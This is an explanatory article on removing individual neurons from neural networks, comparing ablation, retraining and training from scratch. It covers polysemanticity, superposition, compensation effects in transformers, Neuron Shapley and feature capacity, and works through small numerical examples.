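# Removing and retraining individual neurons: effects on polysemanticity and on model performance

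## Neurons, features and three ways to take a unit away

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small numerical parts, called units or neurons. Training adjusts the connections between them until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns jobs to individual units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one contributes. One old method is to remove a unit and see what changes. This is called ablation, a term from biology that the computer scientist Allen Newell brought into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

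An experimenter can study the removal of a unit in three ways: silence it in a trained network and measure the damage immediately, silence it and train the network further before measuring, or train a new network that never had the unit. What the removal reveals depends on the method, but the experiments look alike, so it is easy to treat a result from one as if it held for another. Many units also respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so even a clean result about a unit may not be about a single function.

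### What a unit is

A unit takes a list of numbers x, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed function:

h = a(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one per input, and w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b is the bias, and a is the activation function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result h is a single number, the unit's activation. Training changes w and b but not a.

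The simplest network of such units is the multilayer perceptron. Every unit in a layer receives the same input x, which is the previous layer's output, and applies its own w and b. A unit affects the rest of the network only through the next layer's weights on its activation, so holding the activation at zero has the same effect as deleting those weights.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images for many years, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The weights that link one unit to another might form a 5-by-5 grid. The unit's output is a grid of activations called a feature map, and researchers usually count the entire map as one unit. Removing the unit therefore removes the detector at every position in the image.

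Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between words, while a feed-forward layer is a small perceptron that processes each word or word fragment separately. It expands the fragment's vector into a longer list of hidden activations, then projects the list back down. The units are the entries of the longer list, and each adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by its activation. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 units, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752. Many recent models, including Llama, use a gated variant that multiplies the activated sum by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, so h can be strongly negative as well as positive.

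Only some of the numbers inside a network are units in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves "neuron" for the coordinates of layers with a privileged basis, where something in the architecture, usually the activation function, makes the individual coordinates special. A word embedding, the vector that stands for a word at a language model's input, has no such basis. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M and undoing it with M⁻¹ in the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. Some papers nonetheless use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output vector, or even for a single weight, and removing one of those is a different experiment from removing a neuron in the stricter sense.

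### Features, and units that carry several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that helps it do its task, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a passage is in Korean. Elhage and colleagues, however, consider three working definitions without committing to any. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for any scalar function of the input, and reserves "meaningful feature" for one that tracks a property a person could describe.

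Most work on the subject assumes that features correspond to directions. On this linear view, a layer's activations form a vector, with one entry per unit, that is a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input and dᵢ is a fixed direction. A single unit carries feature i if dᵢ lies along that unit's axis; otherwise, several units share the feature.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, are good candidates. They respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. In one of several tests, Olah and colleagues rotated an image that excited one detector. That detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation took over, and together the detectors covered all orientations. The researchers also set weights by hand to detect curves and got units that behaved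 much like the trained ones. But they acknowledged that some rare second stimulus might also activate the detectors.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The textbook example is unit 4e:55 in the same network, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used an optimisation method to generate images that excite it as strongly as possible, which produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the unit was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Language models have similar units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small transformer that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

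The textbook case is now in dispute. The dispute began on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case famous and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata found that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. A revision two weeks later, which Head Topics describes in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, acknowledges that the unit still detects cats and cars and describes the V as their shared feature.

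Cammarata makes the same case for units in general. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 a project of Cammarata's at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, whereas Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the estimate is roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation), with another 7% or so doing two related jobs. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi rightly warns against reading this as a leap from 1.7% to 90%. The 2023 count required an automatically written explanation to account for more than half the variance in a unit's activation, which is a much harder test than having one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning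 neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The disagreement over 4e:55 reveals a problem with the definition, whichever side is right. Whether features are "unrelated" is a judgement, and a better description can turn two features into one. The result of a removal experiment doesn't depend on that judgement. If silencing the unit makes the network worse at recognising both cats and cars, both losses are real, whether or not a V shape explains why they occur together.

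### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other: when one is active, others appear to be slightly active too. If most features are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more features may outweigh it. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest when features were usually present, but stored additional features in overlapping directions when they were usually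 absent.

When a network represents more features than it has units, some units must carry several features. Superposition is therefore one possible cause of polysemanticity, and for several years it was the favoured one. Olah and colleagues thought they saw it in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. If they were right, deleting one of those dog units also removes part of the car feature.

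But a unit can be polysemantic without any superposition. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan has set out three ways.

In the simplest case, the features are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the units. Take two features, f₁ and f₂, and two units with activations (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both units respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions and a rotation separates them perfectly. Setting the first unit to zero still damages both features. The later layers apply the old readout, so they receive (f₁ − f₂)/2 instead of f₁ and (f₂ − f₁)/2 instead of f₂.

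Chan argues that training can leave features misaligned with the units because the activation function gives only a weak incentive for alignment when features are sparse. Misalignment does harm mainly when two features occur together, which is rare, so gradient noise or regularisation (a penalty that training adds to keep weights small) can outweigh the incentive. Sometimes misalignment is the natural way to compute. For example, a network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will find units that respond to either, and may call them polysemantic. Chan grants that this does not explain the more extreme cases in language models, where the things that excite a unit seem to have nothing in common.

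Alternatively, the network may represent some features non-linearly, so that no fixed direction corresponds to them. Researchers found some evidence for this in InceptionV1, where scaling up one layer's activations was enough to change their meaning later in the network. Chan still expects most features to be linear, because methods that assume linearity work so well.

In the last of Chan's cases, a network might encode its inputs in something like a dense binary code, or memorise them like a lookup table, with no meaningful features underneath. Theorists use such constructions to prove what networks can represent, but these constructions often need weights so extreme that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce them.

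Chan does not demonstrate any of these in a real model, and thinks superposition probably does cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity that people observe. Bricken and colleagues came closer by training models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the units were still polysemantic. A toy calculation explains the result. Suppose four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. The model has one unit, which is either on or off. If the unit fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty when A occurs, but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the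 unit that fires for both.

When removing a unit makes two functions fail together, that is weak evidence of superposition. Removing a unit from the slanted pair has the same effect, even though a change of coordinates would have separated the functions.

### Three interventions

A network's loss, L, is its average error on some set of data, so lower is better. Each way of taking unit j away produces its own change in loss.

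Ablation fixes the activation hⱼ at a constant in the trained network and leaves every other weight as it was. The constant may be zero or something else, such as the unit's average activation. The change is

Δ_ablate = L(trained network with hⱼ fixed) − L(trained network)

and it measures what the network loses now, with all its other parts still set up to work alongside the missing one.

Retraining after removal starts from the same damaged network and trains the remaining weights further:

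Δ_retrain = L(network without unit j, after further training) − L(trained network)

This is what the network still lacks after it has adapted. For a fair comparison, the intact network should get the same amount of extra training. Otherwise, improvements from the extra training would be mistaken for effects of the removal.

Training from scratch without the unit begins again from random initial weights, with the layer one unit narrower throughout:

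Δ_scratch = L(new network trained without the unit) − L(new network trained with it)

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, and a network that starts from different random weights has no particular unit that corresponds to unit j in the old one. The experiment therefore measures the value of having one more unit, whatever that unit would have learned to do, rather than the value of unit j. Two training runs differ by chance even at equal width, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of that value.

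By definition, Δ_retrain can exceed Δ_ablate on the training data only if the further training makes the network perform worse. If training always found the best possible weights, Δ_retrain would equal Δ_scratch, because both procedures search the same set of narrower networks. Real training may not find them, so a gap between Δ_retrain and Δ_scratch can show that the starting weights affected the result.

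A very small network shows how much the answers can differ. Its input is a number x between 0 and 1, and two identical units both compute h1 = h2 = x. The output, 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, equals the target, x. Fixing h1 at zero halves the output. With squared error as the loss and x spread evenly over its range, Δ_ablate is one quarter of the average of x², or 1/12. This result alone would suggest that the network depends on h1 for half of its output.

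If the remaining output weight is then trained, gradient descent (the standard procedure, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss) pushes it up from 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, each step removes a third of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the weight is above 0.99. In the limit the weight reaches 1, and both the error and Δ_retrain are zero. Δ_scratch is also zero, because a new network with a single unit can learn the same function from scratch. The trained network depended on h1 even though the task didn't require it. The effects of single ablations also don't add up here, since fixing both units at zero raises the loss by 1/3, four times the increase from fixing either one.

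In the one-unit model of Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, fixing the mixed unit at "off" makes the model always predict C or D. It gives A and B a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite whenever either occurs. After retraining, a model with no unit guesses evenly among the four words, for a loss of ln 4. Both Δ_retrain and Δ_scratch are therefore ln 2, about 0.69. The unit did reduce the loss, but most of the damage from ablation came from the rest of the model still treating "off" as information.

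Networks with the same loss can also have units that carry different inputs. Suppose a network must reproduce two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with average zero and the same variance, through two units that have no activation function and carry one input each. Removing the first unit raises the loss by the variance of x₁. Retraining does not lower it, and a network trained from scratch with one unit does no better, so all three changes in loss are the same. In the retrained network, the surviving unit still carries x₂ alone, because it is already at a minimum of the loss and gradient descent does not move it. The unit in the network trained from scratch will almost certainly carry a mixture of x₁ and x₂, since every mixture, suitably scaled, gives the same loss.

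## Ablating a unit in a trained network, and how other units mask the result

To ablate a unit in a trained network, an experimenter first runs test data through the intact network to get a baseline loss. The experimenter then runs the same data again but replaces the unit's activation with another value, which the later layers use in their computations. Δ_ablate is the new loss minus the baseline loss.

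Besides the unit and the replacement value, the result depends on two less obvious choices, the loss and the data. The loss can compare the ablated network's outputs with the correct answers or with the intact network's outputs. Comparing with the intact network's outputs counts any change as damage, even an improvement. If the data contain no Korean, ablating a unit that responds only to Korean will not increase the loss.

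### Choosing the replacement value

The most common way to ablate a unit is to replace its activation with zero. Mean ablation instead uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resampling uses its activation on another input, drawn at random each time. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using the constant that minimizes the ablated network's loss.

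None of these values depends on the current input, so all of them remove everything the unit conveyed about it. They can still produce very different losses. Take the earlier network with two identical units, h1 = h2 = x, and the output 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, which should equal x. Fixing h1 at a constant c makes the output miss its target by 0.5·(c − x). With x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is

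¼·[(c − ½)² + 1/12]

which gives these results:

| Replacement for h1 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1/12 |
| Its value on another random input | 1/24 |
| Its mean, ½ | 1/48 |
| The optimal constant, also ½ | 1/48 |

The unit's apparent importance varies fourfold across the rows, although it carries the same information in each. The mean is the best constant here because the output is linear in h1 and the loss is a squared error. When there are non-linear layers between the unit and the output, the best constant is usually not the mean, and Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

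No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than the optimal constant. Resampling, for example, draws a different constant each time, so its loss is an average of the losses those constants would give, none of which is lower than the optimal constant's.

### A fixed unit is a deleted unit plus a change of bias

Unit k in the next layer receives the sum

z_k = b_k + w_k1·h_1 + w_k2·h_2 + …

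where b_k is its bias and w_ki is its weight on unit i. Fixing h_j at c turns the term w_kj·h_j into the constant w_kj·c, which can move into the bias:

z_k = (b_k + w_kj·c) + the terms for all units except j

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that fixing unit j's output at a constant c is the same as removing the unit and adjusting the next layer's biases. If c is zero, the biases don't change.

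Zero, mean and optimal ablation thus produce the same narrower network with different biases. Optimal ablation is a small step towards retraining, since it sets the biases by gradient descent. But gradient descent adjusts only one number, c, which shifts all the biases in proportion to the old weights w_kj, whereas retraining can change every remaining weight independently.

No single set of biases reproduces resampling, because c changes from one input to the next. For mean ablation in convolutional networks, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, calculated a separate mean for every position in a feature map. The equivalent shift therefore varies by position too, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer has one bias for the whole map.

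### Zero or the mean?

Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tracked accuracy as they ablated more and more feature maps. Fixing the maps at zero reduced accuracy significantly less than fixing them at their means, so they used zero for their main experiments. This happened even though the mean seems more neutral, since it is the constant closest to the unit's activations in squared distance.

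Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. They ranked the units of fully connected networks by measures such as how much information each activation carries about the class, then ablated them one after another. Whether zero or the mean was the better replacement depended on the activation function, the regularisation during training and the order of removal. With ReLU units and dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, zero was better, by a wide margin in the second layer. With a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, the mean was sometimes better. The two replacements hardly differed in the first layer.

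The networks were of a different kind, so this is not a failed replication. Because both groups also removed many units at once, neither result shows which value is better for a single unit. But the results do show that the mean isn't reliably the less damaging choice.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Its mean is 1, but it never outputs 1, so training has not adjusted the later layers to that value. They receive 0 most of the time. Dropout makes them receive 0 even more often during training, which would fit the results of Amjad and colleagues, although they did not test this explanation.

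In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tried the most common value instead, which would be 0 in this case. Their "neurons" are coordinates inside an attention layer and have no activation function, so they are not units in the sense used here. They fixed a random half of these coordinates in Mistral 7B, a language model that normally predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. The differences between these are small, as one would expect when most of the coordinates vary symmetrically around zero. Resampling lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but the resampled values came from random or machine-generated text, which probably caused much of the extra damage.

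### Damage from the replacement itself

Suppose a unit's activation is 2 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false. If later layers respond in proportion to the activation, setting it to zero signals "true" more strongly than any true statement does, because zero is further from 4 than 2 is. Ablation then increases the loss on false statements both by removing the unit's information and by giving later layers a wrong signal.

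Li and Janson call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another. It can also create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, such as when the altered unit indicates a true statement and all the others indicate a false one, so the later layers may respond erratically. Morcos and colleagues likewise warned that performance would probably suffer drastically if the replacement value were very unlikely given the unit's usual activations.

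To see how large the effect is, Li and Janson ablated the attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so the extra damage comes from spoofing. It made up at least two-thirds of the importance that the standard methods would assign to a typical component.

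Those percentages may not apply to single units. A head or a block outputs a long vector, which can be replaced badly in far more ways than the single number a unit outputs.

Optimal ablation doesn't always remove the problem either. In the one-unit model from the previous section, "on" and "off" each rule out two of the four inputs, so the loss is infinite whichever constant the experimenter picks.

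### Compensation in the same forward pass

Spoofing exaggerates a unit's importance, but an ablation can also understate it, because later layers recompute their outputs from the altered activations and some of the resulting changes may offset the damage. This compensation happens within a single forward pass and changes no weights, unlike repair through further training. Most of the evidence is about attention heads and whole layers of language models, and much less is about single neurons.

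In a transformer, each layer adds its output vector to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Apart from a normalisation step, a logit is a sum of contributions, so researchers can calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct token, which is called the component's direct effect. If ablating the component changed nothing later in the network, the logit would fall by that amount. If an attention head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, changes later in the network have made up the other 0.3.

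Researchers first reported such changes in 2022, in GPT-2 small. A few heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads began to copy the name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain person plays, and ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token's logit. Some later feed-forward layers had been lowering that logit, and they now lowered it less. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored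 about 70% of the lost logit.

"Interpretability in the Wild", which reported the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout might have caused them, since it trains a network to cope with missing activations. But the DeepMind model also compensated and was trained without dropout, so compensation can arise without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B across a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the head's direct effect, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

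Part of the compensation comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the stream also shrinks so that everything left is scaled up by 2%, the logit is 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer the figure only as a rough indication. They also warned that zero ablation can change the size of the stream more than other methods do, so the choice of replacement value affects the compensation as well as the damage.

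Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that partly compensate for an ablated attention head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and one of these neurons responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest sources of compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

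### Standing opposition, not an emergency response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) intervenes on single neurons and makes a strong case against the idea, suggested by the term "self-repair", that a network detects a fault and responds to it. Rushing and Nanda had already doubted this idea. The study had four language models judge whether short factual statements were true. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron carried about 53% of the signal that separated the right answer from the wrong one. In each of the other models, a pair of neurons carried a similar share.

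Deleting a neuron shows the rest of the network in only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that was responding all along. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the main neuron's signal by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is its normal activation, λ = −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

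E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neuron, and the slope γ is how strongly the component responds to it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning that the component counteracts the main neuron in normal operation and does so less as the main neuron's signal fades. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the score for the right answer by 2.1 in the intact model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neuron's signal, the later neuron's contribution rose to +3.9.

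Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±½ fairly well, which is evidence against a component that stays inactive until the damage passes some threshold. But the task was narrow, and the researchers chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the 52-to-16 ratio is weak evidence about networks in general. Also, some components were combinations of neurons or parts of attention heads.

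The λ scale also describes standard ablation, which sets a unit to zero. For the unit that is at 2 for true statements and 4 for false ones, this corresponds to λ = 3 on a true statement, which triples the signal, and λ = −3 on a false one, which triples and reverses it.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled the output of the one before, even when nothing had been ablated. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output, the cancellation changed roughly in proportion. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output. This pattern can't fully explain compensation, because GPT-2 didn't show it, yet researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

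### A backup unit that never fires

Compensation also makes it risky to conclude that a unit does nothing because its removal changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues give a toy formula for a part that contributes only when another part has failed, and two ReLU units are enough to build one. Let x again lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x − h1)
output = h1 + h2

The second unit, h2, is in a later layer and receives both x and h1. In the intact network, h1 equals x, so h2 is zero on every input and the output is x, as it should be. Anyone who inspected h2's activations would call it dead, and ablating it has no effect.

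If the experimenter fixes h1 at zero, the second unit computes ReLU(x − 0) = x, and the output is still correct. Ablating h1 therefore has no effect either, even though h1 produces the entire output in the intact network. Fixing both units at zero makes the output always zero and raises the mean squared error to 1/3, although the two single ablations would have suggested that neither unit matters.

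h2 is normally inactive only because h1 cancels its input. The weights of h2 are fixed, so it computes the same function throughout, and no separate mechanism detects a fault.

Real backups are harder to find than this suggests, because nobody knows in advance which components to remove together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their ablation effects and checks whether the eight known backup heads rank above the others. The score is the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the network intact, the score was 0.60. It rose to 0.94 when the researchers first removed the three main name movers and then ranked heads by how much their effects had grown.

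A component with no measured effect may still affect the output on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in other kinds of text even when the main name movers are intact. They act as backups only on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A zero effect therefore applies only to the dataset, replacement value and state of the rest of the network that were tested.

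### Why single effects don't add up

Ablating either unit of the backup pair alone has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of 1/3. In other networks, the single effects add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose two units each hold an independent random bit, and the network must report whether the bits differ. Fixing either bit leaves the network right only half the time, which lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. Fixing both also lowers accuracy by 50 points, not 100, because fixing one already reduces it to chance.

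In the example of the head and the opposing neuron, ablating the head alone lowers the logit by 0.3, and ablating the neuron alone raises it by 0.7. These effects add up to a gain of 0.4, but ablating both lowers the logit by 0.3.

In trained networks, too, other units can mask the effect of removing one. Amjad and colleagues ablated units cumulatively because removing just one often changed almost nothing, and the joint effect was often larger than the sum of the single effects. Meyes and colleagues had already seen this larger joint effect in pairs of units. In the models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. When only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

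Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten heads one at a time. All ten retrieve information from earlier in the text. With each removal, heads that normally suppress copied words tended to do so less. By the tenth, their suppression was almost gone, so reducing it further could offset little more damage. Meanwhile, backup heads contributed more.

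Testing every pair of units would still miss the importance of a unit with two backups, because one backup would always remain. It would also take about 4.7 million tests for a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 units.

### Averaging over subsets with Neuron Shapley

One response is to measure a unit's effect in many partly ablated networks and take the average. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced a method of this kind, Neuron Shapley, in 2020. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

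Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in S are intact. The Shapley value of unit j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units. The first bracket is a weight and the second is what unit j adds to that set. Equivalently, one can remove all the units in a random order, note how much performance drops when it is unit j's turn, and average over all possible orders. The values of all the units always add up to the difference between the intact network and one with every unit ablated.

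In the backup network, removing the first unit has no effect on performance, and removing the second lowers it by 1/3, regardless of which unit is removed first. Each unit is second in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 1/6. For the pair of random bits, the first removal lowers performance by 50 points and the second has no further effect, so each bit has a value of 25 points. Shapley values therefore give credit to the silent backup, and they sum to the total effect of removing both units.

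But an average also discards information. In the network with two identical units, removing the first (with zero as the replacement) raises the loss by 1/12, and removing the second raises it by another 1/4. The average is again 1/6. The two networks therefore have the same Shapley values, although both units contribute equally in one intact network and only one unit contributes in the other. Identifying which unit is responsible in the intact network requires the separate effects as well as the average.

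The exact calculation also requires measuring performance for every subset of units. For n units, that is 2ⁿ measurements, or 1,024 for ten units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, researchers must sample random removal orders. Each order requires a measurement after every removal, more than 300,000 for GPT-2 XL, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of measurements by abandoning an order once the network has stopped working, since later removals can't do much more harm. They also concentrate the sampling on units for which it is still unclear whether they are among the most important.

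A less obvious drawback is that most of these measurements come from badly damaged networks. When units are removed in a random order, unit j is equally likely to be removed at any point, so on average half of the other units are already gone. Any problem with the replacement value is then repeated across thousands of removed units, and the result partly describes states that the network would never be in.

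Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, also ablate components in many combinations. They count a group of components as unimportant for an input only if the output stays about the same when they ablate any of them, in any combination and by any amount, rather than averaging each component's effects. They test this with random partial ablations. By this standard, either unit in the backup network could count as unimportant, but not both at once. So far they have applied the method to pieces of weight matrices in toy models, not to neurons.

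## Measuring how many features a neuron carries

Ablation measures how much a network's loss depends on a unit, but not how many features the unit carries. A unit with a large effect may carry one important feature or several minor ones. To count a unit's features, a researcher must first decide what the features are. Some measures rely on class labels, or on artificial data whose features the experimenter chose. Others sort the inputs that activate a unit into groups and count the groups.

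A layer with two neurons and three features will serve as an example throughout. When a feature is present at strength one, it adds these amounts to the neurons' sums:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1/2 | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −1/2 | −√3/2 ≈ −0.87 |

Two neurons represent three features, so the features are in superposition. The features are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, on a plane with one axis per neuron. The neurons have no activation function at first, so their activations can be negative.

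### Class selectivity

Image classifiers come with labelled data, so the easiest measure uses the labels. Take a unit's average activation on the images of each class. Let μ_max be the highest of these averages and μ_rest the mean of all the others. The class selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

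The index only makes sense if activations are never negative. Suppose each feature in the example marks one class. Neuron 1's averages are then 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and its index is 1.5/0.5 = 3, which is outside the index's range. With a ReLU, the averages become 1, 0 and 0, and the index is 1.

Plettscher's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, uses low class selectivity and polysemanticity interchangeably. But a class is not a feature, so a unit can have low class selectivity while carrying one feature, or high class selectivity while carrying several. For example, a unit that detects fur might have an average activation of 1 on five animal classes and 0 on five vehicle classes. It carries one feature, yet its selectivity index is only (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9), or about 0.38.

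A unit that responds equally to two unrelated classes and to nothing else is polysemantic by any definition. With ten classes, its index is 0.8. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its index is 0.998, so it would look almost perfectly selective. This happens because the second class hardly affects an average over 999 classes.

### Feature capacity

Instead of asking how many features a neuron has, one can ask how much of a layer each feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this the feature's capacity. If wᵢ is the arrow for feature i, its capacity is

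Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator depends only on the feature's own length, and the denominator adds interference from the others. A feature at right angles to all the rest has a capacity of 1. A feature that the layer doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at least 1 and at most the number of neurons.

In the example, each arrow's product with itself is 1, and its product with either of the others is −1/2. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the maximum for two neurons.

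Capacity also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a later layer reads out feature i as a sum of the neurons' activations weighted by wᵢ. Then Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and this readout. For feature 1, the readout is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, and two-thirds of its variance comes from f₁, so C₁ = ⅔.

Deleting a neuron removes one coordinate from every arrow. With a single coordinate left, a feature's capacity is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights:

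| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 deleted | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 deleted | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Deleting either neuron lowers the total from 2 to 1, but the effect on each feature depends on which neuron is deleted. Deleting neuron 2 doesn't affect feature 1, which never used it, but the readout for feature 2 becomes −½f₁ + ¼f₂ + ¼f₃, which mostly reflects feature 1. Deleting neuron 1 removes feature 1, and the remaining neuron carries only the difference between features 2 and 3, so it can't distinguish both being present from both being absent.

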